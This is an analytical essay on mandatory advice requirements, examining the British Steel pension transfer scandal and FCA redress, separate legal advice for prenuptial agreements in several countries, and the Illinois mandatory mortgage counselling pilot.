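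In December the trustees wrote to about 12,000 members who had asked for a quotation. The letter, which the FCA had helped to arrange, warned that a transfer would not be the best choice for most people. It also mentioned investment scams and the legal duty to take advice, but did not warn that the advice itself might be poor. Only 2,054 transfers had gone through by January, so most of those who left did so after the warning. The letter may have deterred some of the others, but members had to weigh it against a recommendation to transfer from an adviser they had met.

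The advice requirement also seems to have made others less watchful. The Pensions Regulator, the steelworkers' union Community and the scheme's administrators told the National Audit Office that they had not expected so many members to leave, and had thought that safeguards such as compulsory advice would prevent harm.

### How the regulator reached 46 percent

In June 2018 the FCA began reviewing advisers' files to find out how much of the advice was bad. Reviewers used each file to judge whether the adviser had taken reasonable steps to make sure that a transfer was suitable for the client, regardless of whether the client had lost money. If too much information was missing to tell, they marked the advice "unclear". The National Audit Office published early results that compared British Steel transfers with transfers elsewhere.

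| FCA file review | Suitable | Unclear | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Steel (192 files) | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| Other transfers (377 files) | 55% | 28% | 17% |

The FCA's *Consumer redress scheme for unsuitable advice to transfer out* (2022) describes the larger sample behind the later figure of 46 percent. Reviewers read 302 files from 36 firms that the FCA already considered higher-risk. They added 63 files from 53 other firms, drawn at random within subgroups of a list of 295. Because the higher-risk firms were heavily over-represented, a statistician weighted the results to reflect all the transfers that both groups of firms had arranged. The sample omitted a third group of firms, responsible for around 1,000 transfers, because the FCA did not yet have a complete list of them.

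Most of the advice firms that answered the FCA's consultation disputed that failure had been widespread. They objected to the size of the second group, the weighting and the reviewers' questionnaire. Some said they had done their best for clients under an impossible deadline. When the FCA rechecked the files, it found two suitable ones that it had recorded as unsuitable, and three for which it could not find the analysis. Correcting for these left the estimate at 46 percent. The sampling method is standard, and the more serious problem is the use of only 63 files to draw conclusions about hundreds of small firms.

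Bad advice was much less common at firms that arranged fewer than ten British Steel transfers, where the FCA estimated that about 19 percent of advice was unsuitable. This is close to the 17 percent for transfers elsewhere, which the National Audit Office presents as the rate for the market generally but the FCA says comes from higher-risk firms. If the FCA is right, the normal rate was probably lower and British Steel was even more unusual. A smaller FCA review of transfer advice given in 2015 and 2016 had also found 17 percent unsuitable and another 36 percent unclear. In other kinds of financial advice, about 4 percent was unsuitable.

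Contingent charging was also common in the rest of the market, so it cannot explain the whole difference. British Steel differed in having many inexperienced clients who all faced the same deadline. Firms that had been told to expect complex individual work used standard templates to get through the queue. The FCA also found that advisers gave too much weight to the client's wish to leave the scheme and too little to the income the client would need in retirement. Many clients wanted to leave because of rumours that their advisers were supposed to correct, although advisers who deferred to them may have believed they were respecting the clients' autonomy.

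The FCA (2026) has since said that 54 percent of the advice was suitable. This figure appears to come from subtracting the unsuitable 46 percent from the total. If so, it counts unclear files as suitable. In the early round, reviewers could confirm only 21 percent as suitable.

### Losses and compensation

Members who had received bad advice could complain to the adviser and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the firm had failed, they could claim from the industry-funded Financial Services Compensation Scheme. The National Audit Office found an average loss of £82,600 among 670 of these claims, with losses ranging from nothing to £489,000. The average covers only clients of failed firms, so it may not be typical.

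The compensation scheme capped payments at £50,000 per claim if the firm failed before April 2019 and £85,000 if it failed later. The 670 members had lost £55.3 million in total and received £37.3 million, which left them £18 million short.

By March 2022 only a quarter of the members who had taken advice to transfer had sought redress by complaining individually. Some did not know whether their advice had been bad. Others told the FCA that they felt awkward complaining about their own decision or did not want to challenge their adviser. The FCA therefore introduced a compulsory scheme, which began in February 2023 and covered advice given between 26 May 2016 and 29 March 2018. It included members automatically unless they opted out or their case had already been dealt with.

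Each firm had to review its own advice by 28 September 2023 and pay for any loss that unsuitable advice had caused. Letting firms judge themselves was an odd choice, but the FCA built in some checks. Firms had to use its questionnaire, report their results, and pass on the details of clients whose advice they had rated suitable, so that the FCA could remind those clients of their right to go to the ombudsman. By the end of April 2024, firms had rated 1,079 cases unsuitable and 1,073 suitable, according to the FCA. The even split broadly matches the earlier estimate, and firms had an incentive to be lenient with themselves. The ombudsman had resolved 344 complaints by then and upheld 55 percent of them.

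A second calculation determined compensation. The firm owed the cost of an annuity that would replace the lost pension, minus the current value of the member's pot. Suppose the woman with the £12,000 pension has £250,000 in her pot. If a matching annuity costs £300,000, the firm owes her £50,000. If interest rates rise and the annuity costs only £209,000, the firm owes her nothing, even though the advice was just as bad.

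Interest rates rose, and the scheme paid far less than planned. In November 2022 the FCA expected around 1,100 people to receive £49 million. By April 2024 only 360 people had received offers, worth £8.7 million in total. The calculation showed no loss in 70 percent of the unsuitable cases. Including earlier complaints and claims, at least 1,870 former members have received offers totalling about £106 million, and an estimated 1,744 received unsuitable advice but no offer.

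The FCA said it wanted to put members back, as far as possible, where they would have been if they had not transferred. The Complaints Commissioner thought it should not have described the redress scheme this way. A member who could buy an annuity on the day the money arrived would have been roughly restored to that position. But many were too young to do so, and had to keep the money invested and hope that it would still buy the same income years later. They will bear the shortfall if annuity prices rise again before they retire, and will be better off if prices fall further. They would not have faced this risk with a guaranteed income.

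Former members proposed that the FCA arrange annuities for them, either in bulk or with payments starting at retirement, which would have come closer to restoring what they had lost. The FCA replied that its talks with providers had remained general, that it could not force people to take a particular product, and that the cost might exceed what a court would award. The Complaints Commissioner found no sufficiently developed alternative that the FCA had unreasonably rejected, so recommended no further compensation.

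### The Commissioner and the regulator disagree

On 26 March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner published a final report on complaints from 189 former members. The Commissioner upheld the most important complaint, that the FCA was "consistently behind the curve" before, during and after the transfers. The Commissioner accepted that the advisers were the main cause of the losses but found that the FCA had contributed, and found no fault with the FCA's action against two firms. The FCA rejected the main finding in a reply published the same day, arguing that the Commissioner had judged it with hindsight.

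The FCA and the Complaints Commissioner disagree most sharply about when the FCA knew enough to act. The FCA says it first had "actionable intelligence" on 7 and 8 November 2017, at an advisers' conference in Birmingham, and that British Steel was unique. The Commissioner replies that the danger was familiar. In 2014 the FCA had found a third of the advice unsuitable in a set of transfers that employers had encouraged with incentives. In April 2015 it had predicted a "strong likelihood of consumer detriment" in its own risk assessment, and Tata's plans had been in the news since March 2016.

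The Commissioner's argument seems stronger. The FCA told the National Audit Office that it first heard concerns about British Steel in the summer of 2017, and that its supervisors were gathering intelligence by September. It could have written then to every firm permitted to advise on transfers and asked which were seeing steelworkers. The FCA does accept that organisations shared information poorly.

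The Commissioner also considered the rules themselves inadequate. They allowed contingent charging, set too low a standard for advisers' qualifications, and let small firms take on hundreds of transfers without enough capital or insurance to pay for their mistakes. The FCA answers that the rules were sound, that firms broke them, and that advisers had been required since 2007 to presume a transfer unsuitable. Both can be right, because the presumption was a good rule but gave clients weak protection when advisers lost their fee by recommending against a transfer.

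The FCA says it could not have banned contingent charging immediately, because major rule changes require consultation and a cost-benefit analysis. This is a reasonable defence for autumn 2017, but it explains less of the delay that followed. In October 2018 the FCA decided not to change the rules for the time being, and Ellis, in *FCA delays decision on DB transfer contingent charging ban*, reported its view that the evidence did not show contingent charging to be the main problem. The ban began about two and a half years after it was first publicly suggested. At that pace, the FCA would have had to start work in spring 2015, as soon as the new pension freedoms took effect, to protect the steelworkers.

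The FCA adds that a sudden ban could have driven advisers away and left steelworkers unable to get advice. Because advice was compulsory, they could not then have transferred. By the FCA's presumption against transferring, this would have been better for most of them, though not for those with a good reason to leave.

The Commissioner and the FCA also disagree about compensation. The Commissioner found that the FCA should have set up its scheme earlier, when more firms still had insurance that would pay. The FCA says that encouraging individual complaints looked quicker at first, and that it changed course when evidence in April 2021 showed this was not working. It also declined to publish a new evaluation of its lessons from the case, saying it had already set them out elsewhere.

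### The ban on contingent charging

Since 1 October 2020 firms have had to charge the same for advice on a transfer whether or not the client goes ahead. The limited exceptions, which the FCA's *Regulator Assessment* calls "carve-outs", cover people in serious ill health or financial hardship, who might be unable to pay for advice without the money from a transfer.

The same package introduced a shorter and cheaper service called abridged advice. Financial Reporter explains that an adviser can use it to recommend staying or to say that it is unclear without full advice whether a transfer would help, but not to recommend a transfer. Advisers who recommend a transfer must also consider the client's current workplace pension as a destination, since it usually has lower charges.

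Bridger and colleagues concluded that the package had broadly achieved its intended effect. But they did not measure whether advice had become more suitable, the package's main purpose, because they judged that collecting enough files would burden firms too much. The FCA's routine supervision suggests that unsuitable advice has been falling, but this evidence comes from small samples of firms chosen for their risk. In a 2024 survey, net satisfaction among people who had transferred within the previous four years was 68 percent. However, only 218 people answered, and someone who left a secure pension unwisely may not find out until the money runs low in old age.

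The numbers of clients and transfers have certainly collapsed:

| Year to March | Clients advised | Transfers | Specialist advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 58,956 | 32,452 | 3,614 |
| 2021 | 40,701 | 25,126 | 3,596 |
| 2022 | 36,216 | 22,434 | 2,926 |
| 2023 | 23,549 | 13,765 | 2,357 |
| 2024 | 9,239 | 3,981 | 1,646 |

The ban probably caused only part of this fall. Rising interest rates cut transfer values from late 2021, which made leaving less tempting, and bad publicity about British Steel must have put some people off. There was also a larger fall, in absolute terms, well before the ban. Advisers recommended transfers to 70,761 people in the year to September 2018 and to 32,213 in the following year, according to figures in the National Audit Office report.

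According to the same figures, advisers recommended a transfer to 58 percent of their clients in the year before the ban took effect and to 63 percent in the first year afterwards. This casts doubt on the idea that the ban made them more willing to advise against a transfer. It does not prove that the ban failed, because people with a weak case may have dropped out after abridged advice or decided not to pay for full advice they expected to dislike. But it does mean that transfers fell because fewer people got full advice, not because advisers turned down a larger share of them.

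Bridger and colleagues estimated the ban's effect by comparing firms that had used contingent charging with firms that had not, before and after the change. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra decline among the first group is the effect of the ban. They estimated that the ban caused about 129 firms to stop giving transfer advice in the year after it was announced and, using a related model, 195 by September 2022. Other versions of the analysis gave weaker results, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rising insurance costs were also pushing firms out. The typical firm's premium roughly doubled in real terms between March 2019 and September 2022, with most of the increase before the ban.

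A fall in the number of advisers might do no harm if those who left were giving bad advice. The number of high-risk firms was rising before the announcement and fell after it. But most of the firms that had concerned the FCA in 2018 had already left the market by the end of that year, probably because supervisors had visited them.

The FCA expected the ban to cut the average fee for clients who transferred by £2,500 to £3,500. But the fee for clients advised to transfer, which had risen from about £5,500 to £6,900 in the two years before the ban, levelled off at around £7,100. Clients advised to stay now pay more than before, when many paid nothing. Abridged advice has reduced this increase a little, because clients advised to stay pay £600 to £900 for it on average, and many get it free.

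Some consumers have complained to the FCA that they cannot find an adviser, or that they should not have to use one. The cost matters most for small pensions, because the £30,000 threshold above which advice is required does not depend on fees. Someone with a pension worth just over £30,000 would spend almost a quarter of it on full advice at the average price, and they cannot lawfully transfer the pension without advice.

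## Separate lawyers before a prenuptial agreement

A prenuptial agreement sets out how a couple will divide their property if they divorce, and often whether one will support the other. The decider is normally the poorer partner, who gives up claims that a court would otherwise recognise, and the interested party is the richer one. Unlike pension trustees, who must hold back the money until a member has seen an adviser, no registrar asks for a lawyer's certificate before marrying a couple. Courts usually look into the advice only once the marriage has ended, which may be decades later. The main incentive to get the poorer partner a lawyer is therefore the richer partner's fear that a court will later disregard the agreement, and that fear is much better founded in some countries than in others.

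| | Requirement | If the poorer partner had no lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | A separate lawyer for each partner | Void, unless the defect did no material harm |
| Australia | A separate lawyer for each partner | Not binding, unless releasing the couple would be unjust |
| California | A lawyer or a written waiver, and seven days | Can bind on property, but not on spousal support |
| US uniform act (2012) | A real opportunity to hire a lawyer | Can bind if it contains a plain-language notice |
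| Germany | One notary for both partners | Can bind, because the notary advises both |
| England and Wales | None | The court weighs the lack of advice with everything else |

### Advice as a condition

New Zealand couples normally share their home and other relationship property equally once they have been together for three years. The Property (Relationships) Act 1976 lets them agree otherwise in writing, but each must first take independent legal advice. Each partner's lawyer witnesses their client's signature and certifies that they explained the effect and implications of the agreement to the client before they signed. A court can still set the agreement aside if enforcing it would cause serious injustice.

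Australia also requires each partner to receive independent legal advice before signing, as Go To Court explains. Under the Family Law Act 1975, the lawyer must advise the client on how the agreement affects their rights and on its advantages and disadvantages for them. If either partner did not receive this advice, the court normally regains its power to divide the couple's property as it thinks just.

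A judge can easily check whether these meetings took place, but will find it much harder to tell whether the client was able to act on her lawyer's advice.

### Thorne v Kennedy

In the High Court of Australia case *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), Ms Thorne had the legal advice that the Australian Act requires. Her lawyer called the agreement the worst she had ever seen, and her advice was correct. The case is therefore a good test of what accurate advice can do for someone who is not in a position to follow it.

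The woman was 36 and had no substantial assets. Barnett's *Thorn in the Side of Prenuptial Agreements?* reports that her fiancé was 67 and worth between $18 million and $24 million. They met on a website for potential brides, according to the joint judgment quoted in the law society journal LSJ. The agreement gave her $50,000 if they separated after at least three years of marriage.

Ms Thorne's solicitor saw why a warning might fail, and wrote that she had been put in a position where she had to sign, however unfair the terms, if the wedding was to go ahead. HopgoodGanim's *Pre-nuptial agreements* notes that she signed four days before the ceremony. According to Lander & Rogers, her husband telephoned while she was discussing the second agreement with her lawyer and told her to "hurry up".

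They separated almost four years later, and Mr Kennedy died during the case, so his estate defended the agreements. The trial judge found duress arising from unequal bargaining power. Stacks Law Firm's *Prenup signed on eve of wedding* quotes the judge as saying of the wife's situation that "there was no outcome to her that was fair and reasonable". In 2016 the Full Court of the Family Court reversed this decision and held that both agreements were binding.

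The Full Court had a respectable argument. Mr Kennedy had said from the start that his wealth was for his children, he had not lied about what he owned, and he was free not to marry. Ms Thorne knew this, and she signed after an independent lawyer told her how bad the terms were. If that agreement does not bind, it is fair to ask how a rich man could make one that does.

The High Court restored the trial judge's result. Five of the seven judges found undue influence because Ms Thorne's circumstances had left her unable to choose freely whether to sign. Their joint judgment listed considerations for later cases. According to ERA Legal's *Financial agreements*, these include whether the offer was negotiable, any threat to end the engagement, the time for reflection, the nature of the relationship and the partners' relative wealth. Independent advice is also on the list, so it is evidence of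 a free choice but not proof.

All seven judges found unconscionable conduct, and that finding rested more on Mr Kennedy's behaviour. He knew how dependent his fiancée was, had helped to make her so by bringing her to Australia, and had created the urgency by producing the agreement so close to the wedding. Australian Contract Law notes that Justice Gordon rejected the finding of undue influence and relied on unconscionable conduct alone. In her view, Ms Thorne was able to understand the agreement and decide whether to sign, but she was at a special disadvantage and Mr Kennedy exploited it.

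Justice Gordon's account seems the better one. She accepted that the woman decided rationally, which answers the objection that the court treated a well-advised woman as incapable of deciding. If the woman had refused to sign, she would have lost the marriage and probably her future in Australia, while signing would cost her money only if the marriage failed. A sensible person might have signed too, even with a better explanation from the lawyer.

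Cooper Grace Ward's *The impact of power imbalance and undue influence on financial agreements* (2017) similarly treats unequal bargaining power and the lack of any fair or reasonable alternative as decisive in the case. A lawyer can sometimes create an alternative by negotiating or by getting the wedding postponed. Ms Thorne's lawyer had little to bargain with, since Mr Kennedy was willing to call off the marriage and Ms Thorne was not. The advice did eventually help her, but only as evidence that the terms were plainly bad when she signed and that she signed anyway.

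### California after the Bonds case

California's rules grew out of a case in which the poorer partner had no lawyer. In February 1988 the baseball player Barry Bonds and his fiancée Sun, who had recently moved from Sweden, signed an agreement at his lawyers' office the day before their wedding in Las Vegas. Each gave up any claim to what the other earned during the marriage. His pay was then modest for a professional player, but when they separated in 1994 he was making millions of dollars a year.

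In *In re Marriage of Bonds* (2000), the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected an appeal court's view that judges should examine a prenuptial agreement especially strictly if only one partner had a lawyer. It treated the wife's lack of a lawyer as one factor in deciding whether she had signed voluntarily, and upheld the trial judge's finding that she had. There was evidence that the husband's lawyers had told her she could get her own lawyer, that she understood the basic terms, and that the couple could easily have postponed the wedding because it was small.

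The state legislature responded with a law that took effect in 2002. A court must now treat an agreement as involuntary unless the partner challenging it either had an independent lawyer or waived one in a separate document after being advised to find one. Someone who goes without a lawyer must also receive a written explanation of the rights they are giving up, in a language they know well, and sign a statement naming whoever provided it. At least seven days must pass before signing, and since 2020 these have been counted from the day the person receives the final version, whether or not they have a lawyer.

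The waiver weakens the requirement because a partner who can press someone to sign an agreement can usually press them to sign a waiver too. The written explanation can come from the richer partner's lawyer. California is stricter about spousal support, which a person cannot give up without a lawyer. Even if they had a lawyer, the court will not enforce that part of the agreement if it would be unconscionable at the time of the divorce.

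These rules would have made the Bonds agreement very difficult to enforce, but they would have helped Ms Thorne less, because she had a lawyer and signed the agreement seven days after first seeing it. She would have had to rely on the general rules against duress and undue influence, much as she did in Australia.

### A chance to hire a lawyer

The Uniform Premarital and Marital Agreements Act of 2012, a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for American states to adopt, instead requires *access* to independent legal representation. Before signing, a partner must have had reasonable time to decide whether to hire a lawyer, find one, get advice and consider it. If one partner has a lawyer, the other must also be able to afford one, or the partner with the lawyer must agree to pay.

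People who have this access can still choose to do without a lawyer, but the agreement must then include either a prominent notice of the kinds of rights they may be losing or a plain-language explanation of the changes to those rights. This puts into law something close to Scanlon's idea that what matters is the opportunity to choose well. The act deals with the cost of advice more directly than California does, and it spares people who don't want a lawyer from paying for one. However, a notice doesn't help people who don't read it. Only Colorado and North Dakota have adopted the act.

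### One notary for both partners

German couples must sign a prenuptial agreement together in front of a notary, a qualified lawyer who holds a public office. The notary has to find out what the couple want, explain the legal consequences and take care that an inexperienced partner is not put at a disadvantage. Both partners therefore hear a legal explanation, and one professional usually costs less than two.

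A notary must be impartial, which limits the advice he can give. A lawyer acting for the poorer partner can tell her to refuse, or to hold out for a share of the house, but a notary who did so would be taking sides. The German courts have made up for some of this by reviewing the agreements. In 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favour of a woman who, while pregnant, had given up maintenance because her fiancé would not otherwise marry her. It held that courts must not simply enforce an agreement in which one partner's dominance has produced a one-sided burden. Since 2004 judges have asked whether an agreement was so unfair when the couple signed it that it was never valid, and whether it would be wrong for a spouse to rely on it at the divorce.

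### England after Radmacher v Granatino

The leading English case concerned a German agreement. Nicolas Granatino, a French banker in London, was engaged to Katrin Radmacher, who came from a very rich German family. Her father intended to give her more of the family's wealth when she married, but only if a prenuptial agreement prevented her husband from claiming any of it, according to The Irish Times' *Prenuptial agreement should have 'decisive weight'*. The couple signed the agreement in Germany on 1 August 1998, when he was 27 and she was 29.

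Russell-Cooke's *Tying the knot tighter* (2010) records that the husband turned down the chance to take legal advice on the prenuptial agreement. It was in German and he had no translation, though he learned the basic terms in English. The notary was unhappy about the missing translation and considered postponing the signing, but the couple wanted to sign before returning to London. They separated after eight years and two children. By then he had left a job paying £120,000 a year for academic work that paid around £30,000.

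In 2010 the UK Supreme Court held the husband to the agreement by eight votes to one. Under the test set out in UK Human Rights Blog's *Pre-nuptial agreements have force in English law* (2010), a court should give effect to an agreement that each partner entered freely and with full appreciation of its implications, unless holding them to it would be unfair in the circumstances. The majority thought sound legal advice was desirable, but what mattered was that the husband had the information material to his decision. He understood that he was giving up any claim on his wife's money, and he could easily have found out more.

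The Supreme Court's judgment, published by The National Archives, quotes an earlier government proposal under which no agreement would be binding if either partner had lacked independent advice or if the couple had a child. Mr Granatino's agreement would have failed on both counts, so the result would have been the opposite.

Mr Granatino was held to his agreement even though he had no lawyer, while Ms Thorne was released from hers even though she had an excellent one. Whether someone had a lawyer can be a poor guide to how freely they signed. The two results are easier to reconcile if we consider what each could have done instead of signing. Mr Granatino had a well-paid career and a life in London whether or not he married.

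### How advice works in English practice

In ordinary English divorces, advice seems to matter more than *Radmacher* suggests, and mostly to help the richer partner. For *Unreported nuptial agreements in England and Wales*, Thompson (2025) interviewed 23 barristers and judges about cases that never reach the law reports. Many of these cases settle at a hearing where a judge gives a non-binding view of the likely result. Her interviewees said it is very hard for someone who has had independent advice to argue that they signed under pressure. As one put it, "if you've got a lawyer, you can't run undue influence". Two compared the position with that of wives who guarantee their husbands' debts.

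The threat that led Ms Thorne to sign, a refusal to marry without an agreement, also carries little weight as evidence of undue influence. One interviewee said it could not possibly be undue influence, because someone who does not sign does not marry, and so has no claim. Barristers have learned to argue instead that the agreement fails to meet their client's needs.

Advice before the wedding can still make a difference. Thompson describes a couple who never married because the poorer partner would not sign a statement that they had entered the agreement freely. The poorer partner's lawyer had repeatedly objected that the other side was applying undue pressure. In another case, a wife had no time to take advice, and the judge at the settlement hearing said a court would be unlikely to uphold the agreement. The couple then negotiated without it.

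Lawyers for the richer partner also restrain their own clients. One said she could persuade a wealthy client to offer more by warning him that a court would not hold his wife to terms that left her with nothing. This may protect poorer partners more than their own lawyers' advice does, because it gives the partner with more power a reason to offer better terms.

Thompson approached 70 barristers and judges and did not interview their clients, so her findings describe how lawyers see these cases, not how often any outcome occurs. There appear to be no published figures, for any of the countries discussed here, on how often courts set aside agreements that both partners signed with lawyers. Reported cases can't supply that figure because they mostly involve very rich couples, and in England only about one divorcing couple in ten goes to court over money. No one seems to have counted the people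 who took advice and then refused to sign.

### Proposals to make agreements binding

In 2014 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, proposed a *qualifying nuptial agreement* that courts would have to enforce like any other contract. The couple would have to exchange financial information and take advice from separate lawyers. Solicitors Journal's *Qualifying and quantifying marriage* explains that the lawyers and clients would all sign a statement confirming the advice. Neither partner could use the agreement to avoid meeting the other's needs or their children's.

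The agreement would also have to be signed more than 28 days before the wedding. According to Family Law, the Commission at first opposed a deadline because it would only move the pressure to an earlier date. Mondaq's *A Fairer End To Relationships* made the same objection in 2026. The objection is fair, but an earlier date still helps because calling off a wedding is easier before the guests have travelled.

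The UK Government revived the plan on 5 June 2026. Its *A fairer end to relationships* keeps the Commission's safeguards and specifies that nobody could waive legal advice or financial disclosure. The lawyer would have to make sure that the client understands the agreement's legal effect and consequences. This is narrower than the Australian duty to discuss advantages and disadvantages, so a lawyer could apparently satisfy it without telling the client that the terms were very bad. The consultation closed in August, according to Legal 500's *Could Prenups Become Legally Binding In England And Wales?* (2026), and in December Stewarts' *New Cohabitation Reforms To Create A Wave Of Disputes* (2026) still described the wider package as proposals. For now, English courts still apply *Radmacher*.

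Compulsory advice could also become superficial. Legal Futures' *Budget nuptial agreements “should provoke alarm”* reports that one website sells a prenuptial package for £1,380, including an hour of advice and a certificate. Another charges £849 and offers to arrange advice for the customer's fiancée for £399 plus VAT. An hour may be enough for the young couple in Thompson's interviews who wanted to protect £20,000 in savings, but it is unlikely to be enough for someone who is about to give up work to raise children and has to imagine a divorce 20 years away.

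The government departs from the 2014 plan on which needs an agreement cannot exclude. Courts would still provide for housing, income and pensions, but would ignore "discretionary needs", meaning luxuries the couple enjoyed during the marriage. Thompson (2026), in *A Fairer End?*, objects that this would weaken the poorer partner's bargaining position before the wedding as well as after it. A richer partner who knows that a court will enforce a meaner agreement has less reason to offer a generous one.

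Thompson is more favourable to the government's separate plan to give unmarried partners a claim when they split up. At present, a woman who has lived with her fiancé for years may leave with almost nothing if she refuses to sign. A claim would make the ultimatum less frightening, which a lawyer's advice cannot do. But it would cover only her needs, and only if the couple had lived together for three years or had a child. Someone like Ms Thorne, who moved countries a few months before her wedding, would usually get nothing.

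## Counselling before a mortgage or bankruptcy

There are almost no statistics on legal advice about prenuptial agreements, but there are good records from 2006, when Illinois sent mortgage applicants to counsellors. *The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2014) found that borrowers who had to attend chose much the same kinds of loan as before, but those who could avoid the session by choosing a safer loan often did. American law also requires counselling before bankruptcy and before a federally insured reverse mortgage, but there is less evidence on the effects of those requirements.

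### The Chicago pilot

Illinois had already tried restricting particular kinds of mortgage, but lenders redesigned them. When regulators targeted loans with a large final payment, lenders moved to loans whose rate was fixed for two or three years and then rose steeply. Michael Madigan, the Speaker of the Illinois House, promoted a law, HB 4050, that would educate borrowers instead. In the Wall Street Journal's *Borrowing Trouble*, he said that counselling clearly worked and that the goal was to "stop the abuse of unsophisticated people".

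The pilot began in September 2006 in ten neighbouring zip codes in southwest Chicago. Whether borrowers had to see a counsellor depended on their credit score, which runs from 300 to 850, and on the loan they wanted. Anyone scoring 620 or less had to go whatever the loan. People scoring 621 to 650 had to go if they chose an interest-only loan, a loan whose rate could change within three years, a loan without full proof of income, or a second refinancing within a year. Borrowers with any score had to go if they chose a loan on which the debt could grow, one with a penalty for early repayment, or one with closing costs above 5 percent.

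The counsellors worked for agencies certified by the federal housing department. The lender had to pay the $300 fee, though some lenders reportedly tried to pass it on. In a session of one to two hours, the counsellor checked the borrower's income and expenses, explained the offer and warned of common pitfalls. Counsellors did not say which mortgage was best, and borrowers could ignore the advice. Counsellors also recorded in a state database whether the loan looked overpriced or unaffordable.

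The county office that records mortgages enforced the law by refusing any mortgage from the pilot area that lacked a certificate of counselling or exemption. A lender could lose its right to repossess the home because of a clerical error. However, the law covered only state-licensed lenders, because Illinois could not regulate federally chartered banks. State-licensed lenders had made 64 percent of the area's mortgages in 2005.

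Agarwal and colleagues report that counsellors found about half of the roughly 1,200 borrowers could not afford their loan or could barely afford it. The interest rate was more than three percentage points above the market rate for 22 percent of borrowers, and 9 percent of the loans showed signs of fraud. Most borrowers with an adjustable rate did not realise that their payments could change.

The pilot was meant to last four years, but the state suspended it after 20 weeks. Lenders and estate agents objected to the cost, and some lenders publicly refused to lend in the area. Community groups called the law discriminatory because about four-fifths of the area's residents were Black or Hispanic.

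### Separating the advice from the hurdle

A counselling requirement can change behaviour because people learn something in the session or because they change their plans to avoid counselling. The second effect would be the same even if the counselling were useless.

To measure the pilot's overall effect, Agarwal and colleagues compared the ten zip codes with 12 others in Chicago that had similar incomes, poverty, unemployment and ethnic make-up. They also matched each loan in the pilot area with the most similar loan made elsewhere in the city in the same month. As in the study of the ban on contingent charging, they treated any change in the pilot area beyond that in the comparison group as the effect.

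If risky loans fell by 9 percentage points in the pilot area and 3 points elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is open to question because politicians chose the area, and four of the ten zip codes were in Madigan's own district. But borrowers on the same streets faced different rules depending on their credit scores, which allows a second comparison that does not depend on how the area was chosen.

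It also let Agarwal and colleagues separate three possible explanations. If the advice worked, the lowest-scoring borrowers should have moved to safer loans, because all of them had to attend a session. If borrowers took the state's list of risky loans as a warning, every group should have avoided those loans. If borrowers were avoiding the session, each group should have avoided only the loans that would have required them to attend one. The table gives the results for lenders that stayed in the area.

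| Credit score | Loans that triggered counselling | Change in risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| 620 or less | All | No clear change |
| 621–650 | Interest-only, early rate changes, little proof of income, repeat refinancing; also those in the row below | 6 to 7 points fewer of the loans listed in this row |
| Above 650 | Growing debt, early repayment penalty, high closing costs | Fewer of the loans listed in this row only |

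This pattern fits avoidance best. *Financial Education versus Costly Counseling* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, reports a reduction in risky loans of between 10 and 40 percent among borrowers who could avoid counselling. The fit is imperfect because borrowers in the middle group also needed counselling for loans with an early repayment penalty or high closing costs, but did not clearly cut back on those.

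It is also uncertain whether borrowers were the ones avoiding the session. About 89 percent of the remaining lenders still offered interest-only loans or loans with early rate changes, but a broker could have steered a customer to another loan to save $300 and keep the deal out of a state database. Lenders seemed to worry about the database. They made fewer loans without full proof of income even to the lowest-scoring borrowers, who had to see a counsellor and bring their financial papers anyway.

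### Why the advice changed so little

The finding about the lowest-scoring borrowers is an average, and some of them probably did benefit. Agarwal and colleagues obtained records of 191 sessions from one counselling agency. Borrowers abandoned about 19 percent of the loan offers, more often when the counsellor had called the loan unaffordable or fraudulent. Renegotiation was more likely to lower the payments on an unaffordable loan than on one the counsellor had no concerns about.

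Other changes had little to do with the advice. Counsellors commonly recommended fixed rates, yet as many borrowers switched from a fixed rate to an adjustable one as from adjustable to fixed. About half of the problem loans that went ahead kept their original terms. In the wider data, the lowest-scoring borrowers reduced their debt by about $1,500 on average, a marginal result, and did not get better interest rates.

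Borrowers also did not turn down more of the loans that lenders had approved, even though counsellors had told many borrowers that they could not afford theirs. A likely reason is that an offer from a new lender meant another counselling session. Many sessions also took place only a few days before the loan was due to close, and some borrowers needed the money urgently for other bills. Agarwal and colleagues suggest holding the session before anyone schedules a closing. This seems sensible, since a borrower who learns that her loan is overpriced cannot do much about it if she needs the money within days.

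The study is weak evidence against counselling in general because it tested a single session, late in the process, for people with poor credit and little bargaining power.

### Fewer lenders and fewer defaults

The pilot had a much larger effect on the supply of loans. In *Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis*, Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2013) counted 89 active state-licensed lenders in the area before the pilot and 46 during it. New mortgages from these lenders fell by 61 percent, far more than in the comparison areas, while lending by exempt institutions barely changed. The lenders that left were smaller than those that stayed, and somewhat more of their earlier borrowers had defaulted. Some may have left temporarily to make a political point, and lending recovered to the level of the comparison areas as soon as the pilot ended.

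Defaults showed no statistically clear fall among borrowers as a whole. Among borrowers with low credit scores who used state-licensed lenders, the share defaulting within 18 months fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, from about 27 percent, but this fall was statistically significant only in the comparison with individually matched loans. It disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues looked only at lenders that had stayed, so the improvement came from the other lenders leaving, not from what counsellors told borrowers.

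The counsellors' warnings may still have been accurate. Among 121 loans that went ahead, those the counsellors had flagged as overpriced, unaffordable or possibly fraudulent had a default rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the rest. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but a higher rate is what one would expect if the counsellors could recognise bad loans and borrowers took them anyway.

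### Thirteen people counselled in six months

Illinois started another programme on 1 July 2008 under the General Assembly's *765 ILCS 77/70*. It began in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and later spread to Kane, Peoria and Will counties. It covers whole counties instead of selected neighbourhoods. Whether counselling is required depends on features of the loan, such as an adjustable rate, interest-only payments, an early repayment penalty or fees above 5 percent.

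Hardly any borrowers now receive the counselling. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which runs the programme, reports in its *Anti-Predatory Lending Database Semi-Annual Summary Report* (2026) that lenders registered 72,004 loans in the six months to March 2026, of which 452 required counselling. Of the 546 borrowers on those loans, 13 received it. Lenders changed another 421 loans so that they no longer required counselling.

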